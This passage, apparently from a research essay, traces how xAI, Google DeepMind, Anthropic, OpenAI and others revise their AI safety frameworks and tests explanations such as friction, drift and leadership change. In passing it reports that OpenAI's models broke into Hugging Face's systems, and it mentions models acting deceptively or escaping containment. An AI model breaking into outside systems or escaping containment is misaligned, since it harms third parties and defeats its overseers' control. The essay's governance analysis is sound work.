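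The August version also made some commitments more definite. The February draft listed tests of dangerous knowledge with placeholders for the thresholds, such as "X% (e.g. 30%)". In August, xAI required that before release a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. But xAI dropped the other example thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability. This did not break a promise, since the draft applied only to models not yet in development and offered the numbers only as examples.

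The December 2025 revision was much smaller. It altered four commitments, three of which became stronger. xAI (2025) renamed the document, said it complied with California's new law, and kept both conditions for release. The company had previously focused on events with more than 100 deaths, but it now adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

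Six months later, in its second large revision, xAI (2026) dropped both numerical conditions, which outsiders could have checked. It now decides whether the risks are acceptable by applying unspecified criteria with "a margin of security", and it no longer names the tests it uses. It also added harmful manipulation to its list of risks and promised to do a full risk assessment at least once a year and to maintain a written security goal that covers state-sponsored attackers. Outsiders mostly cannot see the new procedures.

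These revisions came at fairly similar intervals but differed greatly in size, so xAI's text did not change at a steady rate. xAI altered 64% of its commitments in six months, then 9% in a little over four, then 71% in six. At the pace of the first period, the December revision would have altered about 47% rather than 9%.

### Regular revisions at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's history looks more like the continuous change that Brown and Eisenhardt saw in computer firms. The four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* came out about nine, eight and seven months apart. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company updates the framework at least annually. The current text provides for a review at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

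Version 3.0, in September 2025, altered 73% of existing commitments, mostly by weakening them. Axios reported on a new category for models that can manipulate people's beliefs. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new wording and found several losses of precision:

- Version 2.0 set a threshold for models that speed up AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".
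- Google DeepMind had promised that it "will" update a safety case, its written argument that a model is acceptably safe. In version 3.0 it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.
- Three named councils had overseen the process. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- A new competitor clause lets the company take into account how much risk a model adds to what rivals' models already pose.

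Google DeepMind's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous ability. On the strict reading, all 17 weakenings were silent.

In the next revision, version 3.1 from April 2026, strengthenings outnumbered weakenings by ten to six. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) lists the main changes. Google DeepMind recommended stronger protection against theft, including by insiders, for models that could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It also introduced lower warning levels, at which a model could do significant but not severe harm. But the company did not restore the numerical example or name the councils again. On the strict reading, all six weakenings were silent, compared with only two of the ten strengthenings, so the changelog covered the strengthenings much better.

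The two revisions Zhu traced contained 32 and 27 material changes, counting additions. Google DeepMind thus changed its framework almost as often in the second period as in the first, though in a different direction, with no burst followed by a calm. Zhu did not trace the company's first revision, from version 1.0 to 2.0, and that period may have been quieter or busier.

Microsoft's only revision was modest for a gap of a full year. One change was to promise discussions about improving the framework at least every twelve months instead of every six. In the changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting" the schedule to fit its regulatory obligations, without saying that the discussions would become less frequent. The changelog had six items for 21 material changes, and the strict silence rate was 86%, the highest of any revision.

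### Changes without a new version

Developers can also change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file but kept its version label or web address. Most of the changes were trivial, such as a corrected surname or repaired text. xAI, for example, replaced its August 2025 framework within two days and removed a government AI safety institute from a list of organisations that had helped it identify dangerous biology topics.

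Only Meta's replacement contained material changes. Meta made them in early 2025 but kept the version number 1.1. The original framework covered models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. The replacement dropped "match or", so a model that only equalled its rivals was no longer covered. The result that would stop Meta from releasing a model also changed, from a catastrophic outcome to a "threat scenario", the document's term for one route to such an outcome.

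The nine replacements contained only two material changes, so frequent hidden edits probably do not explain the large revisions. But Zhu could find a replacement only where an old copy had survived, often in the Internet Archive.

### Testing the pattern

Every safety policy appears to go through long periods of stability broken by sudden change, because its text cannot change between one version and the next. OpenAI's framework, for instance, stayed the same for sixteen months, and then OpenAI altered 78% of it in a day. A company that rethought one commitment a week and published the results once a year would produce the same record. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each made only one revision, so their histories don't show whether the changes came in a burst or from a year's worth of small decisions.

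The only useful evidence is how much revisions differ in size after accounting for the time between them. If companies change their minds at a steady pace, longer gaps should bring larger revisions, and they largely do. The three smallest revisions in the table followed the three shortest gaps. Across all thirteen revisions, the rank correlation between gap and share altered is 0.74 (1 would mean a longer gap always brought a larger revision), though it falls to 0.43 without the three shortest gaps. Much of the apparent contrast between rewrites and minor edits may therefore come from how long a company waited before publishing.

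The first prediction, that a few rewrites contain most of a developer's material changes, is testable only for developers with several revisions. At xAI, two of the four revisions contain 78 of the 88 material changes, or 89%. Those two revisions also cover 72% of the time, so a steady rate of change would have put about 72% of the changes in them. Google DeepMind's changes are spread almost evenly over its two traced revisions, which counts against the prediction.

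Zhu found 170 material changes to Anthropic's policy, 165 of them in versions 2.0 and 3.0, but traced only three of the policy's eight revisions. Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked, for four small revisions among the other five. Zhu skipped these four because a redline discloses every change. That makes sense for measuring undisclosed changes, but it leaves out the revisions that would show whether small changes add up.

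Anthropic issued versions 3.1 to 3.4 within four and a half months of version 3.0. If each had altered a different 7% of the commitments (the share that version 3.1 altered), together they would have altered more than a quarter. At that pace, minor revisions could equal a rewrite in well under a year, contrary to the second prediction. But the later three could equally have changed less than version 3.1 did, or all four could have amended the same few passages. Anthropic then published no further version between July and early December 2026, the longest pause since the rewrite.

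Even someone who traced every version of the policy would miss some of Anthropic's changes. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and its explanation did not connect the two. That document went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the first three from the site that hosted them. The latest version has a changelog, but outsiders can no longer check it against the earlier texts.

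xAI's revisions still show that a framework can change much faster in one period than in the next, though not when staff made the decisions behind the new text. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a developer might even strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or the reverse.

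## Why would a promise stand for years and then go all at once?

A framework can change only when its developer publishes a new version, but that doesn't explain why a company would leave a promise alone for two years and then drop it. Something important may have happened just before, but steady pressure, such as models gradually becoming more capable, can also produce a sudden change. The promise may become hard to keep only after some time, the policy may be hard to revise, or one change may force others. The developer may also have gradually stopped following the promise before it changed the wording.

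### The cost of an if-then commitment arrives late

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of safety frameworks, argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies could adopt if-then commitments without agreeing on whether major risks were imminent, as long as they agreed on what to do if a model became dangerous. Until then, according to the AI newsletter Transformer, a company only has to make a plan and test its models regularly. A company can therefore comply for years without showing whether it would accept the full burden once a model nears the threshold.

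Anthropic's policy shows how this can happen. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and considers the burden reasonable. The higher levels looked much harder because they would probably require Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, was already discussing this problem a year before the rewrite, judging by the title of his talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025).

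Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely. Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching that point. According to Karnofsky, waiting until the last possible moment would have sent other companies a much worse signal. So a developer that looks ahead may drop a demanding promise well before it has to keep it.

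Some of the burden also came before any pause was required. Staff knew that declaring a model over the line could force a pause, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below it. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, though he led the rewrite and is not a neutral witness. A developer under this pressure can avoid both pausing and changing the text by continuing to decide that its models have not crossed the threshold.

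If developers rewrite promises because the difficulty of keeping them arrives late, they should loosen demanding promises that are about to take effect and keep the ones they already meet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, largely supports this. It reports that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and loosened only future ones. The small revision of May 2025 also fits. Anthropic activated ASL-3 that month and narrowed the range of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Karnofsky recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders, and he thought that stopping them was unrealistic in the time available.

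But companies do not always loosen a promise when it later becomes burdensome. When OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was a Critical model, it accepted an expensive pause. Delayed burdens also cannot explain why Anthropic altered 87% of its commitments in version 3.0, because some of these were easy to keep. Zhu found, for example, that Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

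### Why a company might save up its changes

Changing a policy can take a lot of time and work. Karnofsky began pushing for the new version in February 2025, a year before it came out, and describes "a very long and effortful process". Staff had to draft the text and collect comments on it, and the board had to approve it.

The company's reputation also suffers. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific examples. Williams and Freund, who largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change, also report that some people lost trust in its commitments.

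Much of this trouble may be the same whether a company changes one important promise or twenty. If so, it makes sense to save up changes and publish them together. A simple model shows how long a company should wait. Its numbers are made up to illustrate the logic.

Suppose a new policy matches exactly what the company wants, and the gap between the text and the company's preferred policy then grows by one unit a month. Each unit costs the company *k* a month, for example in work it considers wasted. A rewrite of any size costs *F* and closes the gap completely.

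If the company rewrites every *T* months, the gap grows from zero to *T* and averages *T*/2, so it costs *kT*/2 a month. The rewrite costs *F*/*T* a month when spread over the whole interval. Together:

monthly cost = *F*/*T* + *kT*/2

Waiting longer makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −*F*/*T*² + *k*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives the best interval:

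*T* = √(2*F*/*k*)

With *k* = 1, a rewrite with a cost of 18 should come every 6 months and close a gap of 6 units, while one with a cost of 72 should come every 12 months and close a gap of 12. Quadrupling the cost therefore makes rewrites half as frequent and twice as large. People who want to protect a policy by making it painful to change may find that it stays the same for longer and then changes more.

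Adding a delayed cost to the model can make the break look even more sudden. Suppose that *k* is 1 and *F* is 72, so the company plans to rewrite when the gap reaches 12 units. After eight months its models near a threshold, and each unit of gap now costs 4 a month. The best gap at which to rewrite falls to √(2 × 72/4), or 6 units. The gap is already 8, so the company should rewrite immediately. An outsider would see a large rewrite just after the models neared the threshold, although most of the disagreement with the old text had built up beforehand.

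The model fits the link between longer gaps and larger revisions, but almost any kind of steady change would produce the same link. The model fits xAI less well, because xAI made a small revision between two large ones even though the gaps were similar. The small revision came just before California's new law took effect, so xAI may have been working to an outside deadline.

The assumption that every rewrite is equally difficult is also doubtful. Anthropic followed version 3.0 with four revisions in four and a half months, which would make little sense if each required a year of argument. Perhaps some changes are harder to make than others. In that case, a developer would keep making minor edits while saving up the controversial ones, and frequent small revisions would not mean that a large one was unlikely.

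Laws can make revising harder or easier. Zhu notes that California requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of a material modification. Having to justify each revision gives a company a reason to combine its changes. In the European Union, companies that signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess their frameworks at least once a year. This could give them less reason to combine changes, because each assessment completes part of the work of a revision.

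Zhu also proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. In the simple model, this would not encourage them to save up changes. If listing each unit of change adds a burden of *c*, the company bears *c* a month however it groups the changes, so the best interval between revisions stays the same.

### When one change forces others

Some commitments are hard to change separately because they depend on each other, like a smaller version of an organisation's deep structure. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's old list of thresholds and safeguards served as a recommendation to the whole industry, a basis for assessing risk in public, and a target for Anthropic's own staff. Version 3.0 separated these roles. The recommendations became a separate part of the policy, and Anthropic now assesses risk in regular Risk Reports and sets goals for staff in a Frontier Safety Roadmap.

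Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic could not have added the Roadmap while keeping the old promises, because safety teams would have had two conflicting plans. The Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic thinks it can achieve, while the old policy started from whatever would make the risk low. The Risk Reports were easier to combine with the old text, but their writers would have been under constant pressure to argue that each model was below the threshold or safe enough.

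If this explains large rewrites, commitments that depend on each other should change in the same version, and independent ones should mostly stay the same. Anthropic's record is mixed. It changed most of its policy at once in version 3.0, but it had already weakened its promise to pause sixteen months earlier, so even a central commitment could be partly changed without the rest. Using Zhu's released coding of all 710 entries, a researcher could mark which commitments refer to each other and check whether they changed together.

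### Friction in laws and budgets

Political scientists have studied a similar pattern in government. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) begins with Social Security, the US public pension system. Congress made major changes to it in 1939 and then only two very minor ones until 1950, although presidents, commissions and committees kept calling for reform. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77% and extended them to many more people. Spending, which had grown by 3% the year before, grew by 25% the next year and 37% the year after that.

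Jones and colleagues attribute this to friction, the costs that institutions impose on anyone who wants to act. People have to notice a problem, gather information about it and reach agreement. In the simplest version of their theory, the response *R* to a signal *S* from the outside world is

*R* = *βS* − *C*

where *β* is the benefit of responding to the signal and *C* is the cost of acting. Nothing happens until the benefit exceeds the cost. Meanwhile the problem may get worse, so the eventual response is large.

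Researchers can test the theory by looking at the sizes of many changes. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that if governments only made small adjustments to earlier decisions, the changes would follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should produce many tiny changes, few moderate ones and a larger number of extreme ones than a bell curve would. Kurtosis, a statistic that rises with this pattern, is 3 for a normal distribution. Jones and colleagues found an average of about 6 for elections, news coverage and the stock market, where acting is fairly easy. It was 23 for hearings, laws and other parts of the policy process, and 72 for federal budgets.

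These averages hide some exceptions. Laws had a lower kurtosis than congressional hearings, even though passing a law is much harder than holding a hearing. Kurtosis is also very sensitive to a few extreme values. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009), a study of the United States, Belgium and Denmark, therefore added a more stable measure, L-kurtosis. The table compares the two studies' results for some of the US data.

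| US data | Kurtosis, 2003 study | L-kurtosis, 2009 study |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, for comparison | 3 | 0.12 |
| House elections | 3.7 | 0.30 |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.25 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.33 |
| Laws | 23.8 | 0.25 |
| Budget authority, by category | 85.3 | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending | 59.6 | 0.54 |

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that changes become more uneven as an issue moves from public attention to policymaking and then to budgets. Their US figures support only the step from policymaking to budgets. L-kurtosis averages 0.26 for both the four election and news series and the seven policymaking series, but 0.51 for the two budget series. Workman and Thomas (2024) report that researchers still disagree about how best to measure the pattern in budgets. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises a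 warning, later co-written by Bryan Jones himself, about a common way of identifying one extreme form of the pattern.

Thirteen revisions by AI developers are far too few for this kind of test. But if approval procedures were the main source of friction, developers with demanding procedures should revise less often, and the two best-known frameworks show the opposite. Anthropic, which needs its board's approval, has revised its policy eight times, while OpenAI, whose framework has no such requirement, has revised it once.

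Research on friction is more useful for thinking about triggers. Baumgartner and colleagues compare governments to tectonic plates, which stick together while pressure builds and then slip. The size of an earthquake depends on the built-up pressure, and it can start without an extra push. Similarly, a minor event could set off a major rewrite, and a major event could have little effect on a company that had just revised its policy.

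### Drift and the normalisation of deviance

All of these explanations assume that the company takes its written promises seriously until it changes them. The main rival explanation is drift, in which the company gradually stops keeping its promises and later rewrites them to match what it does.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described one form of drift, the normalisation of deviance, in a study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. For years, engineers had seen damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. But each flight returned safely, so managers came to see the damage as acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals could fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe.

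Vaughan argued that experienced people sincerely believed the launch was safe, because their organisation had taught them to read the evidence that way. Her account doesn't require anyone to have knowingly accepted the risk. In the simple model of rewriting costs, by contrast, the company always knows how far its policy is from what it wants.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They describe four causes of drift, which they also find in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft:

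- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success makes people think that a practice is safe.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, which Vaughan called structural secrecy.
- Outside overseers gradually lose their independence.

At Three Mile Island, operators had handled small faults with informal workarounds for so long that their practice had moved far from the written procedures. An AI developer could drift similarly by shortening its tests, granting exceptions or reading its thresholds generously. If no disaster followed, staff might come to regard these departures as normal. The published policy could stand for years because it no longer constrained anyone. When the company updated it to describe what staff already did, years of gradual change would appear in a single version.

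There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Barkett and colleagues say that they have no conclusive proof, and that the revisions of safety policies could equally be a sign that companies are learning. They chose their three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which means that all three ended in disaster. The cases show how drift can work but not how often it leads to harm.

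The thought experiment in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* runs into the same difficulty. It imagines rules that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if a model acted deceptively or escaped containment in a toy example. No company had promised to follow these rules. Models have since met such conditions, and development has continued. Standards may have slipped, or people may have learned that the imagined rules were too crude.

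Zhu used the changelogs to test part of Vaughan's theory. If structural secrecy explains why developers leave out changes, they should omit weakenings and strengthenings about equally, because the writers don't see everything that changed. Developers were vaguer about weakenings, so Zhu concluded that the pattern better fits decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. But the gap is small on the lenient reading, so the test only weakly supports either idea.

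Decoupling would also explain why a promise can last so long. A company that ignores a promise loses almost nothing by leaving it in place. It would have a reason to rewrite the promise only once someone began checking whether the company kept it, for instance because a law required the company to follow its published policy.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of revisions with those of other events. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and refine or strengthen thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, loosen procedures and entrench competitor clauses.

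The test is worth doing, but it could easily give the wrong answer. Competitors release models so often that a competitive event will precede almost any revision. A company might also loosen a promise for competitive reasons because the promise has only just begun to constrain it, without any earlier drift. And a company can loosen its rules because of what it has learned. Karnofsky describes version 3.0 mainly as a correction of design flaws, yet it removed the promise to pause.

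It would be more useful to know what the company did before it changed the text. If the promise lasted because it became hard to keep only later, or because it was hard to revise, staff should largely have followed the old policy until the rewrite. If practice had drifted from the text, staff should already have been taking fewer precautions than the policy required. A gap between practice and text isn't enough to show drift, because practice can also become stricter first, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. Anthropic's decision to keep its existing safeguards in version 3.0 is some evidence against drift, although staff can apply a safeguard less strictly while it remains in the policy.

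Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the dates of revisions with the accounts of researchers who have left AI companies. Several of these accounts describe standards that eroded over a series of uneventful releases. But people who resign over safety are more likely than those who stay to have seen problems, or to have judged them severely.

Routine records would be better evidence. Anthropic, for example, lets customers ask for exemptions from the filters that block dangerous requests. Karnofsky writes that staff deciding on such changes often point out that they would have to explain them in the next update of a public safeguards report. If Anthropic published how many exemptions customers requested and how many it granted each quarter, outsiders could see whether it had become more lenient long before a rewrite or only afterwards.

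## Do rewrites follow changes of leadership?

In research on other industries, a change of leader is the best-supported trigger for a transformation. New chief executives often arrived shortly before transformations at minicomputer makers and banks. This pattern is hard to test on AI developers because the leading ones have rarely changed chief executives. Zhu counts four rewrites at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all made under the person who already led the company when it published its first framework (Dario Amodei, Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis). A rewrite therefore doesn't require a new chief executive, but these cases can't show whether a new one would make a rewrite more likely.

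Boards and heads of safety have changed more often, especially at OpenAI, and they could affect commitments in different ways. A board can dismiss the chief executive or block a release, but it rarely drafts a safety policy itself, so a new board might make little difference until a dispute arises. Replacing board members could lead to a rewrite, but giving a new committee power over releases is itself a rewrite of the governance structure because it changes who decides.

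When the people who run safety work leave, a company loses those most likely to object to a weaker policy and those who know what the old one requires. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about AI, describing the time before they left. If employees are unsure what their company has promised, a few departures could lead it to break commitments without anyone deciding to drop them. Departures could also delay a rewrite by leaving fewer people to write the new text.

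### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. According to Fortune (2024), three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, lost their seats. These directors had tried to overrule Altman.

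The crisis at OpenAI is evidence against the idea that shifts in power set off rewrites, because no rewrite soon followed. The company published its first Preparedness Framework the next month, but that was a new policy, which it had probably begun drafting before the crisis. It then left the text unchanged for sixteen months.

The governance structure changed sooner. In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical safety decisions, with Altman as a member. In September it announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it. These changes made the committee more independent of the chief executive, at least on paper. In the year after the crisis, OpenAI strengthened its published oversight without weakening its framework.

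### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Its leaders, cofounder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

The team also never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to Fortune reporting cited by Obsolete. This commitment was not part of the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could let it lapse without revising the framework. The company had already fallen short when the two leaders resigned, so their departure did not cause the failure but may have partly resulted from it.

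OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, eleven months after the team's end, but by then several other people had left safety roles. The table draws on timelines in Obsolete, Gizmodo and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

| Date | Change in OpenAI's safety leadership |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike leave; the Superalignment team ends |
| July 2024 | OpenAI moves Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness, to other research |
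| August 2024 | John Schulman, who led alignment work, leaves for Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, senior adviser on readiness for AGI, leaves; his team ends |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, who led safety work, leaves |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of Preparedness, moves to another role |
| About October 2025 | Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, leaves |
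| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team |
| July 2026 | Joshua Achiam, Johannes Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, all current or former safety leaders, leave |
| August 2026 | News breaks that Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, has left |

The longest gap between departures in the list is about seven months, so any rewrite OpenAI made between May 2024 and the end of 2026 would have come within a year of a departure, even if departures had no effect. The company published only one new version of its framework in that time, so an outsider who predicted a rewrite after every departure would often have been wrong. A better test would compare several developers, using lists of departures compiled the same way for each.

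### The head of Preparedness and the 2025 framework

Candela's departure seems to match a rewrite most closely. He had run the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, since July 2024. In late March 2025 he gave up the role to become what he called an "intern" on a team applying AI to health care. About three weeks later, on 15 April, OpenAI published the version of its framework that changed 78% of the old commitments, mostly weakening them.

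But OpenAI had begun preparing the new framework before Candela moved. A spokesperson told Obsolete that he "was really closely involved in preparing the successor". His exit therefore did not start the rewrite, and he may have moved on because the work was nearly finished.

A reorganisation may also have left him with less to run. OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group and spread the practical work of preparedness across several teams. Agarwal had led the advisory group for about two months when the new framework came out, and the text described the group's role. This fits the prediction that a rewrite comes within six months of a change in structure, although reorganising the safety staff is a much smaller change than Romanelli and Tushman had in mind.

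Mądry's removal nine months earlier is more likely to have influenced the text. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI reassigned him without a public announcement and released the framework after his successor had taken over. Mądry might have insisted on firmer promises, but there is no public draft from his time to compare with the final version.

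AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, calls OpenAI's new framework clearer than the old one but too vague about its safeguards to be much of a commitment. OpenAI did not publish another version in the year after Candela's move.

### The departures of 2026

Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research teams under one leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

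Such a merger could give safety staff earlier access to new models, or it could leave their work under someone who also has to deliver research results. Chen said the reason was that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to cut safety procedures.

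Senior executives outside safety were leaving too. Fidji Simo, who ranked second to Altman, left in July after a medical leave but remained an adviser. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced their exits in August. Axios reported that OpenAI was reshaping its leadership before an expected public offering, and that its president, Greg Brockman, was becoming more involved across the company. One source called the departures a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. Power shifted beneath Altman, who remained chief executive.

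The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin (2026), who relayed the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, objected that no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

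An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams were responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that several teams shared the work, so it's unclear how much changed in July 2026. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who combined the findings before July, and whether Jain or someone else did so afterwards.

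The framework's text did not change when the team was reportedly disbanded. About a week later, on 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. It also halted some of its work, the first time it had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The procedure for judging whether a model is dangerous therefore still worked well enough to lead OpenAI to halt work, although outsiders can't tell whether the old team would have acted sooner or more strictly.

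In May, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Twelve weeks later, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and it promised to revise the text. In between, several safety leaders left, the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and Astra approached the Critical level. The timing alone can't show that the departures contributed to the change.

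OpenAI's practice became stricter after they left. In August, it required its new monitoring for both reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools, such as programs that run code. In November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a description of its safeguards. By then, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. By early December, it had not published a new framework. The year after Heidecke's exit runs until July 2027, so a rewrite could still fall within that year.

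### Christiano joins the safety committee

OpenAI also added a prominent safety researcher, Paul Christiano, to its oversight. On 9 September 2026, he announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Christiano previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center.

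Christiano accepted the appointment because he thinks AI systems could soon automate AI research, and that rapid progress would then make it much harder to keep them under human control. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He thought neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge the company by behavior they can verify from outside.

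Two months later, OpenAI let outsiders examine more of its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. Christiano had asked for this kind of scrutiny, but OpenAI had said on 18 August, three weeks before he joined, that it intended to involve external organisations, and was already planning to revise the framework.

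OpenAI may have recruited Christiano as part of the same effort, which would make his appointment a result of the change rather than its cause. The next framework should offer better evidence of his influence. If it gives the committee or outside assessors powers that OpenAI had not mentioned before September, his arrival will look more important.

### People who leave because commitments have changed

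Several former employees describe changes that came before they left. Brundage said he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AGI's risks the company considered fit to publish. He had begun to worry about OpenAI's culture before the board crisis, and he said the removal of the three directors "sort of sealed the deal".

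In these accounts, the company's practice changed before the person left. People who leave unhappy may exaggerate what went wrong, and Kokotajlo said he had no view of what happened behind the scenes in November 2023. Still, they often complain about matters the framework didn't cover, such as freedom to publish. The reasons people give for resigning are therefore more useful than the resignation itself. They may reveal changes in practice that no comparison of policy texts would find, even if the resignation doesn't help predict the framework's next version.

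People can also leave because they expect a rewrite, and a plan to sell shares could lead a company both to replace its managers and to simplify its policies. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know when drafting began and who led it. OpenAI has given few of these details.

### Anthropic's rewrite under the same chief executive

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, was the largest rewrite at any of the three leading developers. It did not follow a change of chief executive, as Amodei had held the post since the company's founding.

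However, the person who led the rewrite, Karnofsky, was new. He began pushing for it a month after he joined full-time. This fits Gersick's argument that newcomers find it easier to give up an old arrangement, except that Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks. Anthropic's models would also have approached the difficult thresholds without him. His arrival may have affected when and how thoroughly the company rewrote its policy more than whether it did.

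OpenAI's and Anthropic's behavior in August 2026 suggests that the departure of safety leaders is not a reliable sign of weaker commitments. OpenAI had just lost several safety leaders, yet it paused some of its training. Anthropic, still under its original chief executive, said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a "script flip", because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. The contrast doesn't show that OpenAI had become the safer developer, because the companies' models and the evidence about them differed.

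## Do rewrites follow changes in funding?

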